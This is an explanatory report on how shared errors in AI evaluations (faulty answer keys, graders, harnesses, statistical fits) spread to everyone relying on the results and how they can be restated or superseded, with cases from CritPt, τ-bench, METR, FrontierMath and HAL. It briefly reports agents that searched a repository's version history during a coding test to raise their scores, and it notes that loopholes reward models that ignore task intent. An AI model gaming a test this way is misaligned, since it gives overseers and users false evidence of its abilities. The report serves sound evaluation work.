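# Revising a jointly accepted AI evaluation result after a shared measurement error is found

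## How one error reaches everyone who relied on an evaluation

In 2026 a public leaderboard gave GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model from OpenAI, 32.3% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check 56 of the 70 problems, repair the defective ones and derive the answers independently. On the 54 problems they kept, the model scored 87.5%. If they are right, everyone who had judged the model by the leaderboard score underestimated it.

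An AI evaluation is a test that gives a system a set of tasks and applies a rule to decide how well it did. Good evaluations are expensive to build, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test, so developers, governments, outside reviewers and customers tend to rely on the same few. That exposes them to a *shared measurement error*, which is a flaw in a common part of an evaluation that affects the results of every party using it. A *relying party* is anyone who made a decision or a claim based on the result, such as the company that released a model, the agency that cleared it or the firm that bought it. People disagree about what to do with the old result, which others have already accepted, quoted and acted on, though few object to fixing the test for future use.

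### Where the fault can sit

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Most tasks come with a reference answer, which their makers consider correct. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. A vague question can have a similar effect. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two standard conventions it used, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Across six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues examined 308 apparent model errors and attributed 194 to the question or the reference answer, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. Those proportions do not describe the tests as a whole, because for four of the six, the team looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, where one would expect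 to find faulty items.

Faulty tasks can also raise scores. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that searched a project's version history during a coding test and found information about the code's future state. Their scores rose without a matching rise in the skill the test's makers wanted to measure.

The *harness* is the software that runs a model through the tasks and records what happens. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced a measurement error in work with τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves customers by changing entries in a database. To determine the correct final database, the test's code resets the database, replays the reference solution in it, and never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner does not read the database again after scoring, so this does not affect its results. Chen's harness scored each episode after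 the session had closed, and therefore compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check. When Chen replayed the stored actions from 4,320 episodes against a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The wrong labels resulted from the combination of the benchmark's unsafe reset and the second reading by Chen's own code.

The next part of an evaluation is the *grader*, the code, model or person that decides whether an attempt passed. On one problem about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) where the key had √6·P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the answer zero. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a grader that rejected "$5.00" because the key had "$5". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, whose grader required 96.124991…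 and rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed this and several other problems, the score was 95%. The second run also used a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent), so the 53-point gain cannot be attributed to the fixes alone.

The CritPt result is less clear. Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on the 56 problems even before they repaired any question, so most of the gap to the leaderboard comes from how the two sides ran and graded the test. But the team gave the model tools, and it graded against its own answers because it did not have the official ones. The comparison shows a large discrepancy but not which component caused it.

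The *statistical model* turns individual verdicts into a reported quantity, such as an average, a ranking or an error bar. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of trials. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three independent trials is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%; the chance that it succeeds all three times is 0.75³, about 42%. Both are valid metrics, but a report that labels one as the other is badly wrong even if every verdict is correct. If several trials crash because they hit the same memory limit, they are not independent, and an error bar calculated as if they were will overstate the result's precision. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) reports that only 16% of the studies in a review of 445 benchmarks used any statistical methods to compare models.

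The written conclusion comes last, and it is the part most people read. It can contain clerical mistakes or claim more than the results support. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the report that a developer issues with a model) lists corrections made two days after publication, including figures that carried the wrong model's name. An editor can fix that kind of mistake without rerunning the evaluation. The Oxford Internet Institute gives an example of overclaiming, in which a model does well on multiple-choice medical exams and people conclude that it has a doctor's expertise. That conclusion may be unsupported even if the score is accurate.

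Faults in evaluation software rarely show in the score. Liu (2026) found several on HAL, a leaderboard for agents, and points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that a grader which skips an episode returns a zero, which looks like a failure by the agent.

### Why repetition and agreement do not expose it

Model outputs vary from run to run, and evaluators deal with this by running more trials. That works against noise only. Write the average score over n attempts as

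S = θ + b + e,

where θ is the model's true success rate, b is the systematic error and e is random noise. For independent attempts the typical size of e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term b does not depend on n. Take a model that truly solves 60% of its tasks and a grader that wrongly fails one correct answer in six, so that the expected score is 50%. After 100 attempts the standard error is 5 points, and a cautious reader would still consider 60% possible. After 10,000 attempts it is half a point, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 51%, and the truth now lies far outside it. More data has made the wrong answer look more certain.

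Agreement between parties has the same problem. If two laboratories run the same test with the same grader and both get 50%, their agreement is good evidence against a typing error or an unlucky run. It is almost no evidence about whether the grader is sound, because they would have agreed either way. Checks built into a test can have this defect too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which a model must apply written rules, found errors shared by the procedure that generated the reference answers and the replay used alongside it, as well as errors that tasks inherited through the steps supplied to the model.

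Asking several AI models to check the answer key helps less than their number suggests, since models often make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models unanimously contradicted the key on some questions, but the study treats these questions only as candidates for correction because when two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% after random shuffling. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among more accurate models, which are the ones an auditor would pick.

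If n checkers have errors of equal variance and every pair correlates at ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent checkers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of any such correlation is built in, because all forecasters face the same outcome. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an experiment on rough numerical estimates, repeated draws from one model scattered independently around that model's mean for the question, so averaging them removes noise but not the model's bias. Averaging across fifteen models would have cut the bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87, if the models had erred independently, but on the main set of questions the factor was 1.00,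 meaning no reduction. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

The usefulness of a second opinion depends on which components it shares with the original evaluation. A reviewer who writes new grading code can find errors in the grader, and one who derives the answers from scratch can find errors in the answer key, but rerunning the published package will usually reproduce both kinds of error.

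### Even and uneven errors

An error can affect every model equally or some more than others. In the invented example below, models A, B and C have true scores of 72, 66 and 58. One fault takes 10 points from each. Another takes 10 points from A alone, perhaps because A writes its answers in a format that the grader cannot parse.

| Model | True score | All lose 10 points | Only A loses 10 points |
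|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 62 | 62 |
| B | 66 | 56 | 66 |
| C | 58 | 48 | 58 |

The even error leaves the order of the models and the gaps between their scores intact, so a customer who only wants the best model still picks A. Under the uneven error, that customer buys B. The even error can still do harm if a safety rule applies to any model that scores 60 or more, because it pushes B's score below 60 and exempts B from the rule without changing the ranking.

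Real errors seldom affect every model equally, but some come close. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical exam questions in which AI reviewers rejected 125 items. Removing them raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points, and the only change in order was between two DeepSeek models that had been tied. Chen's database fault affected scores much less evenly. Correcting it took 24 points from one agent and nearly 34 from another, and the agent with the highest recorded score dropped to third of four. Its original lead had been within a statistical tie, but the correction put two other agents clearly ahead of it. Stanford HAI reports a larger change in rank, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from third lowest to second place after researchers revised the test. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leaderboard positions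 shifted on the five benchmarks it examined after the tasks flagged by its audit were removed.

A fault that affects models unevenly usually does so because it interacts with a behaviour the models don't share. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score but were graded on whether they exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction lost points to models that ignored it. NIST likewise objects that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of a task.

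A correction can also be uneven. On PHYBench, the test with the rope problem, GPT-5.6-Sol ranked last of three leading models before the audit and narrowly first after it. The auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol repeatedly failed and removed the defective ones, so defective questions that only its competitors had failed stayed in the test.

### Who relies on whom

A result normally passes from the evaluator to a developer's report, then to an outside reviewer, a regulator or certifier, and finally a customer, though any of them may also go straight to the evaluator. Some detail is lost at each step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, credits the CritPt problems to more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions. It takes its CritPt results from a leaderboard hosted by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, so matching scores on the two sites come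 from a single measurement. Artificial Analysis also uses CritPt in its Intelligence Index, a composite ranking that gives buyers one number for each model. Developers and enterprise buyers watch the index closely, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The current version combines nine evaluations and uses a second version of CritPt, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, but this does not reverse purchases already made on the old scores.

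Developers' reports matter more than rankings because developers base safety decisions on them. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released the related model Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards carried over from an earlier release. An error in the evaluations behind such a judgement becomes an error in the choice of safeguards. An outside reviewer who works from the developer's transcripts, or reruns the same tests, may well repeat the error. It can also reach regulators, since the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as the Oxford Internet Institute notes. A certifier might then issue a *certificate*, a formal statement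 by an authorised body that a system or organisation meets stated requirements, and the customer may receive it with no mention of the grader.

Corrections have to spread by the same route as the error, and they spread poorly. A party that relied on a result generally knows where it came from, but the evaluator behind a public leaderboard has no list of the people who used its results.

How much anyone can do about a shared error depends on how the result came to be jointly accepted. Several parties may have produced it together, as the government institutes in the International Network did in their joint testing. They can then share the records, and each has a say in any correction. Alternatively, one body may have produced the result and others formally recognised it, which means they undertook to treat it as their own. Those others may never have seen a transcript, and when an error is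 found, they have to ask whether their undertaking extends to the corrected figure. Most often in AI, everyone simply uses the same result, as with CritPt, and no agreement obliges the evaluator to warn its users or the users to accept a correction.

People hold three main views on what should then happen to the old result. The first is to recompute it and publish a *restatement*, a corrected result that replaces the earlier one, as Epoch AI did for its mathematics test FrontierMath. The second is to keep the old score with a notice attached, or to let a newer result take precedence while the old record stays readable, which is called *supersession*. The third is *retraction*, a declaration that people should no longer rely on the result or on a recommendation to use the test. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, specifically whether the stored transcripts permit a *re-grade*, in which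 a changed grader scores the old attempts without running the model again, and who can establish the error when all the parties share the faulty component. The rest is about consequences, namely when an error reopens a safety decision, who pays for the correction, what users of the result are owed, and whether a certificate based on the result remains valid.

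## Recompute the score and replace it

The case for restatement is that people act on the published score, so it should be the best estimate available. A customer who looks up a model's score wants to know how good the model is and has little use for what the evaluator believed six months ago. An evaluator that has a better estimate but leaves the old score up will keep misleading new readers.

Models that nobody buys any more need corrected scores too, since people judge progress by comparing old results with new ones. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part. GPT-5.5 had scored about 35% on the uncorrected Tier 4, so comparing the two figures would have shown a jump of about 53 points. *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026), from the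 newsletter The Innermost Loop, put GPT-5.5 at 73% on the corrected version. The gap between the models was therefore 15 points, and the other 38 or so came from the change of test.

A notice that the old scores were too low would not have given readers the second figure. Readers can adjust for an error themselves if it changes every model's score by the same amount and they know that amount. When the error differs between models, subtracting the average error doesn't correct their ranking, so someone has to recompute each score.

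The cost of doing so depends on which part of the evaluation was faulty and on what the evaluator kept.

| Faulty part | Correction | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | New arithmetic | The verdict on every attempt |
| Grader or reference answer | Re-grade | The stored answers or actions, and sometimes a working copy of the test environment |
| Question put to the model | Fresh runs | Access to the same model under the same settings |

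### New arithmetic

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculates *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate. METR has about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

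p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on a task of length t, and the fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. It is one quarter as long as the 50% horizon for a model with a slope of 1, and one sixteenth as long for a model with a slope of one half.

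METR meant to choose the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026, however, its code maximised a different quantity:

10 · Σ w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β².

S is the model's observed success rate on a task, and w is a weight that keeps large groups of similar tasks from dominating. The sum measures how well the curve matches the data. The last term penalises steep slopes, which is a form of regularisation. METR made this penalty negligible by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000.

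Because the penalty grows with β, it made the fitted curve flatter and its match to the data slightly worse. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its 50% horizon, and METR has none longer than 30 hours. The data therefore constrain the left side of the curve more than the right, and flattening the curve moves its 50% point to the right. A weak model's data lie mostly to the right of its 50% point, among long tasks that it fails, so flattening moves that point to the left.

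The 80% horizons were generally too low for both strong and weak models. On a flatter curve, tasks have to be much shorter than h before predicted success reaches 80%. This effect outweighed the rise in h for strong models and added to the fall in h for weak ones, which fits METR's finding that the mistake affected earlier models' 80% horizons more.

In an invented example, a model succeeds on two thirds of four-hour tasks, and the fitted curve passes through that point with or without the penalty. The odds of success there are 2 to 1, so for a slope of β, the 50% horizon is 4 × 2^(1/β) hours and the 80% horizon is 4 ÷ 2^(1/β) hours. If the slope is 0.8 with the penalty and 1 without it, removing the penalty shortens the 50% horizon from about 9.5 to 8 hours and lengthens the 80% horizon from about 1.7 to 2 hours.

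| | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 9.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1.7 hours | 2 hours |
| Predicted success on 1-hour tasks | 86% | 89% |
| Predicted success on 4-hour tasks | 67% | 67% |
| Predicted success on 16-hour tasks | 40% | 33% |

Removing the penalty lowers the 50% horizon by 16% and raises the 80% horizon by 19%. The curves with and without the penalty differ by only three points on one-hour tasks, so a test made up mostly of short tasks can hardly distinguish them.

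In METR's real data, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The error had therefore made progress look somewhat faster than it was, though a 20% fall is only about a third of one doubling. Anyone who used the 50% horizon to judge how capable the latest models were had too high a number, while a firm that used the 80% horizon to decide which jobs to hand to an agent had too low a one.

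METR had kept the verdicts and fits each model's curve separately, so it could restate the scores of every model back to the first GPT-4 without rerunning any of them. In a case like this, there seems to be no good reason to leave the old figures up.

### Grading stored attempts again

Recomputing the score does not help if the verdicts it is based on are wrong. Chen had this problem with his 4,320 τ-bench episodes, which his harness had scored against an overwritten database. He could not reproduce the episodes because the provider offered no way to fix the models' randomness and did not guarantee that a model would stay the same from one day to the next.

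He did have a log of every action the agents took. For each episode, he started from a clean database, executed the recorded actions in order, and compared a hash of the final database with the hash produced by the reference solution. τ-bench also checks whether the agent gave the customer certain information. The fault had not affected that check, so he kept its original results.

A replay could introduce its own errors, so Chen tested for them. In 137 episodes the agent had run out of steps, and those episodes never passed through the faulty code. The replay gave the original verdict for all 137. It also reproduced all 33,402 recorded responses from the agents' tools, character for character. Passes on the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, lowering overall success by 29 points, to 65.5%. All 1,244 episodes whose overall verdict changed went from pass to fail. A grader that compares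 the reference solution with itself should produce this pattern, because that mistake can only turn failures into passes.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The corrected data support two joint leaders, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen3.7-Plus is 8.8 points ahead of DeepSeek, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 16, but only 1.2 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, with an interval that includes zero. DeepSeek's original lead was also small, at 0.28 points, so it would overstate the result to say that the winner changed.

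The effect also varied by task. Scores fell by 19 points on the median task and by more than 40 on nine of the 30. A customer who knew only the average fall of 29 points could not have worked out how an agent does on the tasks that matter to them.

The correction applies only to scores from Chen's own harness, because he attributes the wrong labels to that harness's second reading. He does not claim that τ-bench's runner inflates success rates, so subtracting 29 points from published τ-bench scores based on his study would introduce an error. Other people who have built their own harness around τ-bench may have the same problem. They can easily check by scoring one finished episode twice and seeing whether the result changes.

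The method works only if an outsider can execute the logs and reset the database. Chen tried to extend his audit to a second benchmark but could not reconstruct the correct final state from its logs.

Re-grading is simpler if the model only has to give an answer. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grader was faulty on one of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. FrontierMath requires models to submit each answer as a short piece of Python code, so Epoch could run the stored answers through a repaired grader. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The private set has 48 problems, so each is worth about two points. Re-grading can introduce new errors, but here it involved only one problem and a few answers.

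### Running the models again

Epoch found a second faulty problem that January, this time with the mistake in the question. The stored answers could not be regraded because the models had answered a different question, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) solved it. The cut-off saved money, but a weaker model might have solved the problem and gained two points.

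A third faulty problem was in the small public set. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, which was not the question its author had intended. Epoch corrected the wording but did not change the scores, because it publishes those problems only as illustrations.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports many more corrections five months later. In the release of 12 June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 original problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

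| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Mathematicians had already reviewed each problem, and second reviews of a random sample had led Epoch AI to estimate that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Epoch compared that rate with the one for ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test. (Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, wrongly applies that comparison to the 42%.) The later audit combined AI and human review. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review, still in progress, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch expected most of the flags to be right but promised new scores only after a thorough human review.

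Epoch describes the faults as "small but critical" and does not sort them by kind. The January cases show two kinds: a grader that rejected correct answers, and a question whose wording did not match what its author meant. Scores rose across the board after the June release, so most of the faults probably caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

Epoch's summary gives no before-and-after figures, and those in circulation come from weaker sources. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4. The corrections can barely explain a rise that large. The old private set had 48 problems, so 35.4% means 17 successes. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch removed, removing them would raise its score to 17 out of 41, or 41%. If it had also failed all twelve of the corrected problems and now solved every one, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. So either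 GPT-5.5 had failed nearly all the faulty problems and now solved nearly all the corrected ones, or it also did better on problems that Epoch had not changed. The second could be due to luck, since the margin of error is about seven points, or to a difference in settings.

A fresh run is hard to compare with the original if the settings have changed. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per problem, and it re-ran only a selection of recent, high-performing models under the new limit. Any model last run under the old limit would gain from both the larger allowance and the corrected questions, and its new score would not show how much came from each. Running the old and new questions under the same settings would isolate the effect of the corrections, but it costs twice as much.

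Epoch says that rankings on the corrected version are similar. That is reassuring for a customer who only wanted the best model, but the error could still have affected some models' scores more than others. In Digital Applied's figures, Google's AI co-mathematician went from 48% to 75.6% on Tier 4. It stayed ahead of GPT-5.5, but its lead shrank from nearly 13 points to three. The comparison is rough because the Google system ran without the usual limits on computing power the first time.

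The claim about rankings also covers only models with scores on both versions. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces a post in which Epoch says it has added new scores for "a selection of notable models". Rerunning every model would be expensive, because the rules allow up to a million tokens per problem and one pass through the 326 private problems could use 326 million tokens per model. Some models may also be impossible to rerun because the developer has withdrawn them or changed them under the same name.

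If a model can no longer be run, an evaluator can use its stored verdicts to recompute its score on the problems that did not change, then compare it with newer models on the same problems. FrontierMath has 203 unchanged problems, 31 of them in Tier 4. With 31 problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is about nine points, so only large differences would be detectable. The unchanged problems might also be easier or harder than the rest. Still, this seems better than comparing an old score on the faulty test with a new score on the corrected one.

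### If there was one mistake, there may be others

After an evaluator admits a mistake, people may doubt its corrected result. METR raised this worry about its own work and responded by recalculating the time horizons under a range of other reasonable assumptions. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its highest-scoring model at the time. The model's 50% horizon was 12 hours, near the upper end of the range the tasks cover, so the assumptions matter more for it than for other models.

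| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method after the fix | 12.0 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5.3 hours |

Sharing one slope makes the model simpler, and it predicted best when METR tested each method by leaving out a group of similar tasks and predicting the results on it. The task lengths are uncertain because they come from timing people or from researchers' estimates. METR thinks that 80% of the individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than they appear, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To adjust for this, METR adds more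 noise to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to no noise. The adjustment is very imprecise, and METR cannot rule out any reduction in the horizon from zero to 60%.

In a further experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its actual performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR has removed the penalty, which also made the curve shallower, but failures on trivial tasks still have this effect.

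METR concludes that reasonable choices generally give results within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. This is a fair reason to think the corrected figure still has value. The correction of up to 20% was small compared with the interval, so a decision that depended on it already required more precision than METR had claimed.

It is a weaker answer to someone who wants the best estimate. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon of recent models and often raise the 80% horizon. If the known problems mostly inflate the estimate, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 is probably below 12 hours, and the argument for restatement seems to require publishing a lower number.

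The penalty was a mistake because METR had no good argument for pushing slopes towards zero, but the choice between one slope and many is a matter of judgement. An evaluator that restated its results whenever its judgement shifted would produce figures that nobody could rely on for long, and it would have many opportunities to pick the answer it liked. A sensible rule is to restate results after a mistake and to publish the range that other reasonable methods give. Readers need to see that range next to the headline figure, because the figure alone will look more settled than it is.

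METR's survey deals mainly with its statistical model and gives little assurance about the graders. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. In FrontierMath, further mistakes did turn up. Epoch repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026 and adjusted the scores, and by June it had corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. The January scores were still better than the ones they replaced because they corrected two known faults. But finding those faults was a reason to audit the other 48 problems, and until that audit was done, the restated scores needed a warning that more corrections might follow.

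## Keep the old score and attach a notice or a newer version

One reason to leave the old score on record and publish any correction beside it is that the corrected score may need correcting again. Another is that other people have already built on the old score by the time an evaluator finds an error. Suppose a paper compares two agents by their leaderboard scores. If the evaluator later overwrites those scores, the paper seems to misquote its source, and readers cannot tell whether the paper made a mistake or the leaderboard changed. They also cannot work out how much of the paper's conclusion depended on the error.

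*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a similar problem with Iris, a dataset that researchers use to test classification and clustering algorithms. After years of use, researchers discovered that several well-known versions had different measurements for some observations. If versions aren't numbered, researchers may treat them as one dataset and compare results that came from different data.

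### Scores that changed in place

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra shows how confusing unrecorded changes to figures are. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared the page from 4 September 2026 with copies an internet archive had saved the day before.

| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
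| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% while the score listed for Claude Fable 5.1 changed. Astra's lead was about 10 points in the early afternoon, 20 points three hours later and 15 the next day, so people who quoted the page accurately at different times could have reported different leads.

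OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of available performance. It was considering changing the ExploitBench score back to 5.5% because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Some of the changes helped competitors, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which rose from 56.6% to 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test.

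The explanation may well be right, and Forlini does not show that any of the tests were faulty. But a general statement about noise doesn't explain why Astra's hallucination rate halved and then doubled again. A dated list of changes, like the one in Anthropic's system card, would have taken little work. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes did not surprise him but that companies should report them.

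Revisions before publication are less of a problem. A draft that OpenAI gave to journalists put Astra at 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 test and the live page put it at 99.99%, but few people had reason to rely on the draft.

### What Liu found on HAL

Publishing a list of changes would address the complaint about silent replacement, but the corrected figure could still be wrong. Liu's November 2026 audit is the best evidence on how often that might happen, because it covers both errors in published results and attempts to correct them.

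Part of the audit covers the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton. The paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes 21,730 agent runs on a shared harness designed to eliminate common implementation bugs. HAL publishes its logs, and Liu used them to recalculate parts of the leaderboard without running any agent or calling any model, which revealed three errors.

HAL overstated many of its costs. Its logging library can record a single model call twice, once for a wrapper function and once for the request inside it, and HAL added up every entry. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the true usage and 46 had the correct figure. One Claude Opus 4.1 run on *TAU-bench Airline* is listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99. It had a success rate of 52%, and the next row in HAL's table was another Claude Opus 4.1 run with 50% at $69.78. The extra two points therefore appeared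 to cost about $80, when the difference was about $5 if the second row's cost is right.

Other people have already used HAL's costs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared collection of AI evaluation results, which held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. As a demonstration, it compares the costs of two scaffolds on HAL's version of CORE-Bench. Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.5 ($87 against $169) and Claude Opus 4.1 ($332 against $412). If HAL had doubled the costs of CORE-Agent alone, the correct figures for CORE-Agent would be $84.50 and $206, making it the cheaper scaffold with both models. To find out, someone would have to look up those runs in HAL's logs, which is much easier while HAL still shows the figures that Batzner and colleagues copied.

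The next error affected success rates on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test that Chen also used. HAL ran nine models with two scaffolds, Tool-Calling, which was built for this test, and the Generalist, which handles many tests. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist's success rate was 13 points lower. This made it look as if a general-purpose agent's flexibility greatly reduced its success rate.

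τ-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a certain tool, such as the one that transfers a customer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. The grader then never ran, and HAL recorded a failure. The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

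Any ungraded episode might have been a success, so the true success rate lies between the recorded rate, a, and a + (1 − g), where g is the share of episodes that the grader scored. The range is 0.30 to about 0.79 for the Generalist and about 0.43 to 0.45 for Tool-Calling. Because Tool-Calling's range falls well inside the Generalist's, the published scores could not show which scaffold was better.

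Liu then graded the missing episodes by replaying the agent's actions under τ-bench's rules. The Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. The gain ranged from 7 points for GPT-4.1 to 20 for o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
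| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Each of the Generalist's rates rests on only 40 to 82 episodes, so the small gaps that remain mean little.

Most of the gain comes from tasks that require the agent only to look something up. On these tasks, τ-bench passes the database check whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged. This rule is lenient, since an agent that did nothing would pass the check, but Tool-Calling had benefited from it all along, so it is fair to apply it to both agents. The Generalist's score also rose on tasks that require a change to the database, from 0.28 to 0.33, and each of the 23 episodes that newly passed contains the required change.

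HAL's logs were wrong as well. When τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution, as in Chen's case, it also adds the replayed actions to the list of what the agent did, and HAL stored that list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the log contains the complete reference solution. A model trained on these logs would be trained partly on the reference solutions.

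The contamination also makes the logs hard to re-grade. Among records whose reference solution has at least two actions, not counting any that end the episode, replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded verdict only 70% of the time. This rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

Liu's first report, in September, also needed a correction. It counted an episode as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the record, but in 73 of the Generalist's episodes the harness had added a closing message after them. Liu posted the correction in the same online discussion in November. The re-grade is still an estimate. On Generalist episodes that already had a verdict, the replay matched it only 84% of the time. Nearly all the mismatches were passes that the replay marked as failures, so 0.43 is more likely to be too low than too high. A leaderboard should publish that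 estimate, but it would mislead readers if it replaced 0.30 with 0.43 without saying where the new number came from.

### Re-grades that changed the ranking or broke the scores

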